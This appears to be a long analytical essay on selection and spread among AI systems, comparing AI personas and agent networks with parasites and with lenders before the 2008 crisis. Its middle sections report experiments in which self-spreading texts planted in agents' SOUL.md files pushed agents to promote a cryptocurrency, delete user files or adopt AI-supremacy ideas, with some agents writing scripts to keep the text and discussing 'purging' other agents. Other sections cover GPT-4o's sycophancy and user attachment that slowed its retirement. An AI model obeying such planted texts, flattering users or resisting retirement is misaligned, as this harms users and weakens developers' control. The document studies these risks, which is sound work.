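Suppose a mild persona leads its user to post twice a week for 20 weeks, while a harmful one leads its user to post five times a week for six weeks before the user breaks down. The mild persona produces 40 posts and the harmful one 30, so the mild one spreads further if all posts are equally persuasive. But if the second user's dramatic behaviour makes each post twice as persuasive, the harmful persona spreads further. Douglas mentions this possibility as a difference from ordinary parasites.

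Personas spread most slowly through training data, because each generation takes as long as the gap between one model and the next. Researchers can test for this kind of spread by giving a model a persona's name without describing the persona. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collected 4,536 texts from 12 models, a third of them written after only the instruction "You are Sydney". Sydney was the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Texts written with no instruction served as a comparison. A similar test could show whether later models have absorbed Spiral Personas.

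Douglas predicted that different strains would specialise in different routes within about a year, and that efforts to suppress the personas would lead to subtler ones within months. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, that would count against strong selection, though Douglas cautioned that a small population might go through too few generations for strains to diverge. Lopez did not sort the 2025 cases by route, so there is no baseline for measuring any change in specialisation.

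The analogy with parasites fails in several ways. Patterns of text can recombine far more freely than most parasites' genes, which makes lineages less stable. Companies replace models every few months and can change the environment in which personas spread. Unlike parasites, AI systems may also be able to work out how to spread.

One reader took that last point further and doubted that Darwinian evolution was involved at all, because developers produce models through gradient descent and copies of the weights contain no errors for selection to act on. A sufficiently capable agent could choose parasitism as a tactic when it served the agent's goals and drop it when it did not, without needing many generations or any competition between lineages.

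Another reader argued that AI systems can improve a message directly, by modelling the people or AI systems it is meant to persuade, without waiting for selection. Douglas replied that human culture develops through something between planning and blind evolution. For example, people passed on ways of preparing food for generations without knowing why they worked. Douglas expected selection among partly random variations to remain important for AI personas too, but was very unsure.

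The disagreement matters because the remedies differ. Training a model not to seek influence over its users might prevent deliberate manipulation, but would do less to stop the spread of harmless-seeming text that people like to repost. A third reader thought both views overstated the role of personas. Large numbers of new cases seemed to have ended with GPT-4o, which suggested to this reader that the cause lay in that model's weights and not in anything that could move to another model.

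### Spread among AI agents

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Its agents run on OpenClaw, which activates each agent every few hours and loads the agent's standing instructions from an editable file called SOUL.md. Within days, agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that people were behind much of this. Li used the timing of posts to detect human involvement, since agents running on a schedule post at regular intervals and human prompting makes the intervals irregular. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% posted regularly enough to look autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. In threads that autonomous agents started, the content's characteristic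 features also faded quickly, halving with every 0.72 levels of reply, which would leave about 15% after two replies.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched an archive of Moltbook posts for texts containing requests that agents pass them on. They found about 2,000, from roughly 400 authors, but almost no spread from agent to agent. One campaign called for agents to add an invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts, posting in sync, produced most of its traffic. A few other agents complied, but activity soon died down when the seven stopped. Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, possibly because people became interested in its website.

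Weak heredity may be part of the reason. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 97.9% of Moltbook agents never posted in a community that matched the topic of their profile. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that direct interaction did not make agents more alike. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, but their posts then drifted away from their stated personas, which would make it hard for upvotes to spread a persona.

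Measuring spread is also difficult. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) counts a "cascade" whenever at least two agents use the same phrase of two or more words, and treats the earliest post as the source. It also tests whether agents become more likely to use a phrase after more exposure to it. This test is essential because models with a similar style would produce many such cascades without reading one another's posts.

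Papadopoulos and colleagues did get texts to spread in the laboratory. They connected a clean agent to an "infected" one, whose SOUL.md contained a text with instructions to pass it on. After ten turns each, they wiped the conversation and connected any newly infected agent to new partners, so the text survived only if the agent had saved it in a file. Some texts also told agents to do things like advertise a cryptocurrency or delete a user's files. Agents that had saved these texts in SOUL.md passed them on in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that had used another file.

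Models differed greatly in susceptibility. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Suppose each infected agent meets three others. If all three are susceptible at the 55% rate, it infects 1.65 of them on average and the text spreads. If half of all agents run on an immune model, it infects about 0.8 and the text dies out. Diversity would therefore protect this population from takeover. Using only the immune model would protect it better, at least until somebody found a text that worked on that model.

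The experiments closest to power-seeking used texts about AI supremacy over humans. In teams of coding agents, one such text spread when the agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 or Qwen 3.5, but not when they ran on GPT-5.4 or either Claude model. Some agents that adopted the text wrote scripts to keep it in place and discussed "purging" agents that had not. Harmful texts generally spread less well than harmless ones.

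The researchers also passed texts along chains of up to ten agents, and let a text continue if the next agent was likely to pass on what remained of it. Some texts lost their ideology but spread as well as before. One initially asserted the "systematic superiority" of AI in making decisions, but several agents later it had become a plan to wait for human instructions and perhaps write some monitoring scripts. Each agent had reworded the message, often into a form that the next was more likely to accept. This change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, and it worked against power-seeking. Texts with instructions to copy them word for word kept more of their ideology.

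A short warning in SOUL.md about self-spreading ideas stopped the texts that called for an action from spreading. The researchers then tried more than 150 new versions against Claude Haiku 4.5 with the warning in place, and none spread beyond one agent. Douglas's prediction that defences will lead to evasion may still come true, but evasion was not easy here. The same methods also failed to produce a lasting chain through messages alone on a private copy of Moltbook, where other posts competed for the agents' attention and the agents were less trusting of what they read.

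### How users' attachment kept GPT-4o in service

Users can also affect which models survive by becoming attached to them. In this case the company chooses which models to keep, but its users' feelings influence its criteria.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Engineers made many candidates, and the company picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety and tested them on some of its users. These users preferred a version that staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too eager to validate people and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April.

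After complaints about flattery, OpenAI withdrew HH within days and went back to GG, a version from late March. Chief executive Sam Altman said the last couple of updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic. GG's date suggests it was also the update Lopez blamed for the surge in Spiral Personas.

Users' approval had also shaped the model during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI was selecting deliberately throughout, as a breeder does, but its criterion favoured flattery both when it rewarded answers in training and when it chose between finished versions of the model.

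When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in about 27% and of practical dependence in 13%. OpenAI estimated from a later sample of conversations that 0.15% of users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is more than a million people.

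GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for 190 days after it stopped being the default model, according to dates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). During that time, OpenAI could switch emotional conversations to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o. Wu quotes a member of OpenAI's technical staff who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and added, "I hope it dies soon".

By January 2026, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). The company retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February, a decision that the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called a "calculated breach of trust". Feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI gave more personality and adjustable warmth. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to make these changes. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT had warned staff that the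 safer GPT-5 was not connecting with users, and linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Some of what people liked about GPT-4o therefore passed to its successors by imitation, which made the original easier to retire.

Lopez suspected that the campaign to restore GPT-4o might not have been pure luck for the model, and warned that future models will know this tactic works. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports another researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional connection can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Neither warning is evidence that GPT-4o planned anything. But a model that people love is harder to shut down whether or not it aims to survive, so selecting for warmth could reduce developers' control even without selecting for power-seeking motives.

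OpenAI could still retire GPT-4o because it alone held the weights. Before the final retirement, some users had begun building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). They could try to recreate its personality but could not copy the model. On 17 February OpenAI also withdrew the latest version from its service for outside developers. A fixed version from November 2024 remained available there, but it predates the update that preceded the surge in Spiral Personas.

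## Banks and mortgage lenders before the 2008 financial crisis

AI lineages have competed for only a few years, too short a time to tell whether rare disasters reverse the effects of selection in ordinary times. American mortgage lenders went through both. In the early 2000s, many loosened their lending standards and grew quickly. When house prices fell, they took losses at the same time, which helped cause the 2008 financial crisis.

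Much of the growth was in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with weak credit histories. Subprime lending almost tripled between 2000 and 2006, to $600 billion a year, and rose from 9% to 20% of new mortgages (Dell'Ariccia, Igan and Laeven, 2009, *Credit Booms and Lending Standards*). In evolutionary terms, each lender is a lineage whose rules for approving loans mostly carry over from one year to the next, and its fitness is how fast its lending grows. High reported profits can raise that fitness by attracting investors and staff, and can also lead rivals to copy the lender's rules.

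### How a rare shared loss hides the cost of risk

Suppose that cautious lenders grow 5% a year. Risky lenders grow 8% in a normal year but lose everything in a crash, which has a 1-in-20 chance each year. Risky lenders' average growth is then only 2.6% a year, because 0.95 × 1.08 is 1.026. Yet over ten years without a crash, their size relative to cautious lenders grows by about a third, because (1.08/1.05)¹⁰ is 1.33. The chance of such a decade is 60%.

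If risky lenders instead failed independently, about one in 20 would fail each year while the rest grew 8%, so the group would grow 2.6%. After ten years it would be about a fifth smaller relative to the cautious group, and everyone would have seen the failures. The average loss is the same whether failures are independent or shared, but the covariance between risk-taking and fitness is negative every year when they are independent and positive in 19 years out of 20 when they are shared. With these odds, risky lenders that grow between 5% and 10.5% in normal years outgrow cautious lenders in those years but do worse on average.

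A crash that destroys every risky lender eventually corrects the error, but only after those lenders have grown large. Rescues weaken the correction. Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, note that governments have shaped finance by protecting institutions they consider too big to fail, and that the result is often "survival of the fattest rather than the fittest". Over 19 normal years and one crash, cautious lenders' assets grow to 2.65 times their starting value, while risky lenders' assets reach 4.32 times theirs before the crash. A rescue that preserved more than 61% of the risky lenders' assets would leave them ahead.

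Golden West, a Californian lender, shows how long a cost can stay hidden. It specialised in option ARMs, adjustable-rate mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest due and add the shortfall to their debt. Golden West kept these loans instead of selling them, and simulated how they would perform if house prices fell or interest rates changed. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, quotes Golden West's co-head Herbert Sandler as saying that for 25 years "it worked exactly as the simulations showed". Losses on the loans jumped after the bank Wachovia bought the company and the housing market declined.

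### Traders who underestimate risk

Risk-takers can also prosper over the long run, even after their losses. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models investors who misjudge how much returns vary. Those who underestimate the variation buy more risky assets than they otherwise would. They can still earn higher expected returns than rational investors with a similar dislike of risk, and they are almost certain to eventually hold a large share of all wealth.

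A standard approximation shows why. If an investor puts a fraction x of their wealth into a risky asset with extra return μ and variance σ², the investment adds about xμ − x²σ²/2 to the long-run growth of their wealth. Suppose μ is 4% a year and σ² is 0.04, and a fairly risk-averse investor who knows this puts a quarter of their wealth into the asset. The table compares that investor with others who are equally risk-averse but underestimate the variance.

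| Believed variance | Fraction of wealth in the risky asset | Added long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 0.9% |
| Half the true value | 50% | 1.5% |
| A quarter of the true value | 100% | 2.0% |
| A tenth of the true value | 250%, using borrowed money | −2.5% |

A well-informed investor gives up some growth for safety, so moderate mistakes make wealth grow faster, but large ones lead to ruin. Selection for wealth would therefore favour people who take somewhat more risk than is good for them.

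De Long and colleagues assumed that these investors do not affect prices. If they became numerous, their buying would raise the price of risky assets and reduce the extra return. In some later models that include this effect, investors with mistaken beliefs do not survive. The extra return in De Long and colleagues' model is real, whereas the lenders' risk-taking only appeared profitable. A population can drift towards risk for either reason, and nobody could tell from a decade of growth which reason applied.

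### Whether risky lenders outgrew cautious ones

Countrywide Financial became the largest American mortgage lender of the period. Bruck (2009), in *Angelo's Ashes*, recalls a magazine article from 2003 that celebrated its shares, which had turned $1,000 in 1982 into more than $230,000. Golden West's *Approximate Market Share of Single-Family Residential Mortgage Originations* compares Countrywide with Washington Mutual, another lender that made many risky loans:

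| Year | Countrywide's share of new mortgages | Washington Mutual's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| 2002 | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| 2003 | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| 2005 | 16.4% | 6.9% |

Between 2000 and 2005, Countrywide's lending grew about 25% a year faster than that of all other lenders combined, a far larger advantage than the one in the worked example. By 2005 the company was aiming for 30% of the market by 2010, according to American Banker's *Countrywide Delays 30% Share Goal*.

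Risk-taking does not explain all of this growth. Countrywide had made more than half of its gain in market share by 2003, before it loosened its standards for option ARMs in 2004 and 2005. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a US Senate subcommittee's report, found that higher-risk loans rose from at least 19% of the home loans Washington Mutual made or bought in 2003 to over 47% in 2007. Yet Washington Mutual's share of the market fell by almost a third between 2003 and 2005. Two companies are too few to establish a covariance between risk-taking and growth, and one of these gained market share while the other lost it.

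Wells Fargo provides better evidence that caution was costly. Its chief executive, John Stumpf, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the bank had decided not to offer option ARMs and that "we did lose revenue, and we did lose volume". But the bank made many other high-risk mortgages, and Stumpf had an interest in presenting the decision as a sacrifice.

### Imitation and the entry of new lenders

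Lending standards could also decline without any change in market shares if existing lenders copied riskier ones. This copying belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation. Khuzami (2009), the head of enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, alleged in *Statement at News Conference Announcing Fraud Charges Against Former Countrywide Executives* that Countrywide had a policy of matching any loan that a competitor offered, even when the loan broke Countrywide's own guidelines. The company's chief credit risk officer warned that this turned its guidelines into a "composite of the riskiest products being offered by all of their competitors combined".

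That officer, John McMurray, repeated the warning in a February 2007 email quoted in International Business Times' *Countrywide exec warned about mortgage risks*. He wrote that Countrywide might seem to have ceded its standards to "whoever has the most liberal guidelines".

Diversity among competitors is more dangerous when some of them match their rivals. If each of 20 independent lenders has a 5% chance of offering a reckless loan, a lender that matches them has at least a 64% chance of offering one too. Similarly, if some AI lineages copy the most aggressive one, diversity raises the average level of aggression as well as the chance of one bad case.

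Dell'Ariccia and colleagues looked for effects of competition in more than 50 million mortgage applications from 387 metropolitan areas between 2000 and 2006. They measured lending standards mainly by the percentage of applications that lenders refused, and adjusted for local incomes, unemployment, house prices and other conditions. Subprime lenders refused half of all applications on average. The main results for these lenders were:

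- A rise of one standard deviation in the number of competing lenders went with a fall of 3 percentage points in the refusal rate. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, that means about 65% more lenders.
- A rise of one standard deviation in the number of applications went with a fall of 4 points. That means about 3.5 times as many applications.
- When new lenders gained market share, the subprime lenders already in the area refused fewer applicants.

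An increase in the number of competitors had no significant effect on refusals by prime lenders, which serve borrowers with good credit, and new entrants had a much smaller effect on refusals by these lenders. Lenders had better information about borrowers with good credit. Late payments later rose more sharply in the areas where applications had grown fastest, so lenders had probably not just found better customers.

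The researchers infer that new entrants "forced" local lenders to lower their standards. Entrants also had an advantage unrelated to recklessness, because their funding was cheaper, with interest costs of 2.7% of liabilities against 2.9% for established lenders. The result on entry is also somewhat fragile, since when the researchers pooled prime and subprime lenders, established lenders refused more applicants as entrants gained share. In a later version of the paper, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues emphasise growth in demand for credit instead of competition.

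### Loan sales and pay

Lenders had less reason to worry about defaults if somebody else would bear the loss. In securitisation, a lender sells its mortgages, and a bank bundles them into securities that investors buy. A former fraud specialist at the subprime lender New Century told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a good loan had once meant "one that pays" and came to mean "one that could be sold". Selling loans is somewhat like a rescue in the worked example, because the lender keeps the growth and passes on part of the crash.

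*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) estimated how the ease of selling a loan affected lenders' screening of borrowers. Under an industry rule of thumb, lenders could sell a loan more easily if the borrower's credit score was just above a cutoff of 620. Borrowers just above and just below the cutoff were almost identical on paper, so if lenders had screened both groups equally, those above should have defaulted slightly less. In a 2008 seminar abstract, Keys and colleagues reported that loans just above the cutoff defaulted about 20% more often than those just below it. For example, if 10% of loans just below the cutoff defaulted, about 12% of those just above it would.

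This suggests that lenders made fewer checks when they expected to sell a loan. Some economists think lenders may instead have used the credit score cutoff of 620 as their own signal to investigate an applicant more carefully, in which case the jump in defaults is weak evidence about the effect of securitisation. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) later found that securitisation affected screening in the subprime market for loans with little documentation. Screening declined on information that lenders did not report to investors, so investors could not easily have noticed.

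Staff often had similar incentives. Long Beach, the subprime subsidiary of Washington Mutual, paid its sales staff by the volume of loans they brought in, with little regard for quality, according to the Senate report. At New Century, the president of the lending business cut the internal audit department's budget. A bankruptcy examiner later accused the company of "a brazen obsession with increasing loan originations", according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

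The evidence against chief executives is weaker. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) describe the view that pay schemes encouraged bank executives to take excessive risks at the expense of long-term shareholders. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2009) tested whether executives' incentives before the crisis predicted how their banks performed during it. Banks that relied more on stock options or cash bonuses performed no worse than others. Nor did banks perform better when their chief executives' interests were closer to those of shareholders, and by some measures these banks performed worse. The most telling finding is that chief executives did not sell their shares before the crisis and lost very large sums.

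Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, appears to have been an exception. The Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that he sold nearly $140 million of shares while knowing that the business was deteriorating. One case does not outweigh a comparison of many banks, but that comparison can detect only incentives that differed between banks. If every bank rewarded growth and none penalised later losses, pay could have made the whole industry riskier without predicting which banks would fail.

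### How much each cause explains

No study measures how much of the decline in lending standards came from selection, imitation or incentives, but the data allow rough estimates. In the average metropolitan area, new entrants received about 8% of subprime applications in a year. They refused 47% of applicants, compared with 51% for established lenders, so they would lower the overall refusal rate by 0.08 × 4, or about 0.3 percentage points a year, if other lenders' refusal rates stayed the same. An increase in competitors was associated with a 3-point drop, most of which must therefore have come from changes within firms.

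Washington Mutual's shift towards risky loans also suggests that risky lending could grow without risky lenders displacing cautious ones. If the bank's market share stayed at 7%, raising the proportion of high-risk loans in its lending from 19% to 47% would add about 2 percentage points to their proportion in the whole market.

The actual replacement of cautious firms by risky ones therefore probably explains the smallest part of the decline, although this estimate leaves out growth by established lenders such as Countrywide. The threat of replacement may have mattered much more, since managers who feared losing customers could change their rules long before their firms shrank. Imitation and easy loan sales probably explain more, but they are hard to separate. Countrywide could match its rivals' riskiest products only while investors would buy them. Chief executives' pay explains little about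 which banks did worst.

This matters for the evolutionary argument about AI because a trait can spread through fast imitation even when selection among firms is weak. A regulator who watched only market shares would have missed most of the change.

### How diversified banks came to resemble one another

Some lenders were more aggressive than others, but large banks' assets were becoming more alike. Haldane, of the Bank of England, and May, an ecologist at Oxford, explain that this could happen without anyone acting foolishly, because a bank reduces its own risk by holding a mixture of assets. If every bank holds the same mixture, though, they will all fail together.

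Their simplest model has N banks and N unrelated types of asset. A bank that holds only one type fails with probability e. If each bank holds a different type, the chance that all of them fail is e^N. If every bank instead holds an equal share of every type, the chance that any one fails, and therefore that all fail, is N^N·e^N/N!. For five banks and e = 10%, this gives:

| Chance that | Each bank holds one type of asset | Every bank holds all five types |
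|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 0.026% |
| At least one bank fails | 41% | 0.026% |
| All five banks fail | 0.001% | 0.026% |

When banks all diversify in the same way, each bank is almost 400 times less likely to fail, but a total collapse is 26 times more likely. This is still better if a single failure does severe damage. If the system can survive four failures but not five, it is better for the banks to differ from one another. A company that divides its work among the same AI models as all its competitors would likewise reduce its own risk while increasing the risk that the whole industry fails at once.

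Banks came to rely on similar short-term funding and complex credit securities, and they measured their risks with the same kind of statistical model. VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* gives two reasons to expect banks to become too similar. Governments are more likely to rescue banks that fail together, and individual banks don't account for the danger their similarity creates for others. As tentative evidence, Haldane and May note that the assets of the five largest banks had become more concentrated over ten years, while the five largest hedge funds remained more varied and had much less trouble in the crisis.

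Before 2008, lenders varied in their willingness to take risks, and this did harm because competition and imitation could act on those differences. More variation in what could make them fail would have helped, since a fall in house prices hurt nearly all of them.

### How capital rules limited risk, and how banks avoided them

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners and absorbs losses first. Suppose two banks each have $100 of assets and make $1 of profit a year, but one has $8 of capital and the other has $2, with the rest of their funding borrowed. If they keep their profits, the first bank's capital grows 12.5% in a year and the second's grows 50%. A 3% fall in the value of their assets leaves the first bank with $5 of capital and makes the second insolvent. In good years, competition for growth favours banks with little capital, so regulators set a minimum,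 much as some people propose minimum safety standards for AI.

The first Basel accord, an international agreement of 1988, required banks to have capital equal to at least 8% of their assets after adjusting for risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for $100 of ordinary business loans but only $4 for $100 of home mortgages. From 2002, American banks needed $1.60 for $100 of mortgage securities with the highest credit ratings. A bank could therefore sell its mortgages, buy highly rated securities based on similar mortgages, and cut its required capital by 60% while still depending on house prices.

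Banks could reduce their capital requirement further by moving assets into separate companies and promising to support them. For some short-term promises, American rules required only a tenth of the capital that the bank would have needed to hold the assets itself. Independent mortgage companies such as New Century also made loans without having to meet bank capital rules. Investment banks financed mortgages with short-term loans from money market funds instead of deposits, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

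In *Financial regulation and securitization* (2009), Keys and colleagues found that, among loans intended for sale, those from more heavily regulated lenders were worse. One possible reason is that backers of lightly regulated lenders could withdraw their funding if the loans looked bad. Regulation may have replaced some of that pressure without giving lenders an equally strong reason to be careful.

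Even if every bank had complied with the rules, many could still have failed together. Haldane and May explain that regulators aimed to keep each bank's annual chance of failure below a limit such as 0.1%. For 1,000 banks, that limit allows about one failure a year if they fail independently, but if they are identical, it allows centuries without a failure followed by all of them failing at once. Haldane and May recommend higher requirements for the banks whose failure would do the most damage, and requirements that rise during booms. In the worked example, a rule that cut risky lenders' growth from 8% to below 5% in normal years would remove their advantage before the crash.

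### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Lenders take years to grow because they have to raise money, hire people and find borrowers. If a risky AI lineage had the risky lender's yearly growth advantage in every monthly round of copying, it would grow about 29-fold relative to the cautious lineage over a decade without a crash, while the lender would grow by a third relative to its cautious rival. But AI developers can sometimes undo a mistake far more quickly than lenders can. OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days, while a lender cannot take back thousands of 30-year mortgages.

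Lenders' mistakes also produced losses that people could eventually count. Dell'Ariccia and colleagues could compare refusal rates with later missed payments across hundreds of cities. Power-seeking has no equivalent of a missed payment. An AI system could acquire influence for years without causing a recognisable loss, so an assessor would have even less warning than bank regulators did.

A crash in lending destroys the assets that keep a risky lender in business, so the losses help to remove it, as happened with Washington Mutual and New Century. An AI system, by contrast, can do great damage to other people while its own weights remain intact, and anyone with a copy could run it again. Selection after an AI disaster would so depend much more on whether people decided to remove the lineage and could find all the copies.

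Finally, taking financial risks is not the same as seeking power. Large banks gained some protection from their size, because governments feared the consequences of letting them fail. But Countrywide, with about 16% of the American mortgage market, depended on investors who could refuse to fund it. In 2007 it had trouble selling short-term debt and had to draw on an $11.5 billion credit line, and Bank of America bought it the following year. A power-seeking AI lineage would be much harder to stop if it had already made sure that no one could cut off its computing power.

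## Proposals to gain safety from competition among different AIs

Two recent proposals would use competition among AI systems to protect people, whereas competition among mortgage lenders before 2008 mostly made lending riskier. The first proposal rests on a mathematical result about AIs that compete to advise a user, and the second recommends an "ecosystem" of AIs that keep one another in check. The mathematical result makes a stronger case for diversity than the hedging calculation does, because it holds even if every AI is flawed.

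### Advisers whose biases cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. Each AI favours treatments that work, but also favours its own maker's drugs. Suppose there are three companies, and each AI adds 0.3 to the value of any treatment that uses its maker's drug. In the average of the three AIs' preferences, every drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so the average ranks treatments exactly as the doctor would. If one company didn't offer an AI, the average would be biased against its drugs.

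The general condition is that the user's utility function is close to the convex hull of the AIs' utility functions. A utility function scores each combination of an action and a state of the world, such as prescribing a certain drug to a patient with a certain disease. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the AIs' functions, using weights that are never negative and add up to 1, just as the convex hull of two points is the line segment between them. The condition holds with error ε if some function in the hull, after adding a constant, is never more than ε away from the user's. Adding an AI can enlarge the hull but never shrink it.

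Each provider first commits to a model, and the user then learns how the models behave and decides how to use them. Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no provider could do better by changing only its own model. They prove three results:

1. The user consults every AI. If a perfectly aligned AI could lead the user to the best action, the user does at most 2ε worse than with that AI.
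2. The user reports honest estimates to every AI and usually, but not always, picks the action that seems best. An aligned AI then only needs to be able to teach the user roughly how good each action is. The user still does nearly as well as possible, but with extra error terms.
3. The user tries out the AIs and then relies on the best one. The user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned AI, however much or little such an AI could teach.

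The third result has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the user were more than 2ε worse off than with an aligned AI. Any provider could then win the user by switching to the model that an aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium, this switch would not benefit any provider, so it would not raise any weighted average of their utilities. But one of those averages is within ε of the user's own utility, which the switch would raise by more than 2ε, so that average would have to rise.

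This works only if the providers respond to one another. Collina and colleagues imagine a judge who hears from a prosecution AI and a defence AI about a defendant with a two-thirds chance of being guilty. If each AI ignores the other, the prosecution AI always reports guilt, while the defence AI reports innocence for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A judge who combines the reports is right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. Once the prosecution AI accounts for the defence AI's strategy, it gains by revealing the truth, because the judge will then convict the guilty defendants whom the defence AI reported as innocent.

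### How realistic the condition is

The second result gives a very loose guarantee. For a choice between two actions, the formula requires 600 trillion rounds of conversation to reduce one error term to 0.1 with a 1% chance of failure. Real conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee this. All three results also assume that users draw correct conclusions from what the AIs tell them.

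Collina and colleagues suggest that random errors in training could satisfy the convex hull condition, since they would tend to cancel out. With ten possible actions and ten possible states, their formula requires 415 independently trained AIs for a 95% chance that a simple average is within 0.1 of the user's utility. A better-weighted average might require fewer. But errors that models share, like those Kim and colleagues measured, would not average out, however large the market.

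To test the condition, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would, and treated its answers as the user's preferences. The same model then judged the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the prompt, which stood in for 100 imperfect AIs. The best weighted average of these judgments had about half the squared error of the best single AI. For real people's film ratings, the best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%, although a simple average did worse than the best single AI. In surveys of American opinion, weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people better than any single model did. These results are encouraging for tastes and opinions, but the ethics test used one model for both the user and all the AIs, and none of the tests involved power-seeking.

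The researchers also simulated competition among up to six AIs. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and going from one AI to two usually brought a large improvement. The 2026 ICML version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition did not always help when the condition failed.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), by four of the same researchers, extends the model to many users. If providers can tailor their AIs to each user, every user gets a similar guarantee under a similar condition, and keeps it when new users arrive. If all users get the same version, as with downloadable weights, they may learn almost nothing useful from it, because a provider might withhold information from everyone to stop a few users from acting on it in ways the provider dislikes. The guarantee is therefore weakest for downloadable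 AIs, although they add a great deal of variety to the market.

### An ecosystem of AIs that influence one another

The second proposal came from King's College London in April 2026. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) argues that perfect alignment is impossible, so people should manage misalignment by keeping AIs with different goals. One AI might maximise welfare, another follow strict rules, and a third pursue truth. According to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), if one system becomes harmful, others can counterbalance it. The team rejects a central controller because it would be another agent that nobody could fully control.

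The impossibility argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no procedure can determine, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. An earlier version of the paper, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), describes an AI agent that runs some program internally. The agent's answers settle if the program stops and keep changing if it does not. A procedure that could determine, for every agent, whether its behaviour will settle could therefore determine whether any given program will stop, which Turing proved impossible.

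This rules out a test that works for every possible agent, but it does not prevent developers from verifying a particular agent, or from building only agents that they can verify. The argument also counts against the proposed remedy, since a group of interacting AIs is a computation too. The 2025 version concludes that steering an AI is impossible for the same reason. It also claims that the chance of all agents becoming harmful together falls exponentially as their number grows, but this assumes that the agents are independent.

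The team tested its ideas in ten ethical debates, which produced 1,029 comments. Commercial models debated with a human expert who tried to provoke them, while open models debated with two other open models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, which were instructed to be subversive. One question was how to end the exploitation of nature "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". The commercial models rarely changed their positions, and their comments formed at most five clusters of meaning per topic. The open models changed their positions often, and their comments formed more than 12.

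Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret the open models' variety as resilience. But the two groups faced different numbers and kinds of provocateurs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of openness. More importantly, the experiment measured how far subversive agents could move the others, not whether well-behaved agents could stop a harmful one. Two of the open models, Qwen and Dolphin-Phi, often agreed with the subversive agents. The researchers warn that such divergence is risky if nobody controls it. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents that were hard to influence stopped self-spreading texts, while susceptible ones passed them on.

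### What happens when the set of AIs changes

Neither proposal accounts for selection over which AIs remain in use. In the model by Collina and colleagues, providers care about what the user does but gain nothing from being chosen. Adding selection can remove the conditions that make competition protective.

Suppose a company asks two AIs how much control over its operations to give to automated agents, on a scale from 0 to 1. The company's ideal is 0.5, while the AIs prefer 0.2 and 0.9. Each party's utility is 1 minus the squared distance from its ideal. If the AIs' utilities are averaged with a weight of 4/7 on the first and 3/7 on the second, the result differs from the company's utility only by a constant, so the convex hull condition holds exactly.

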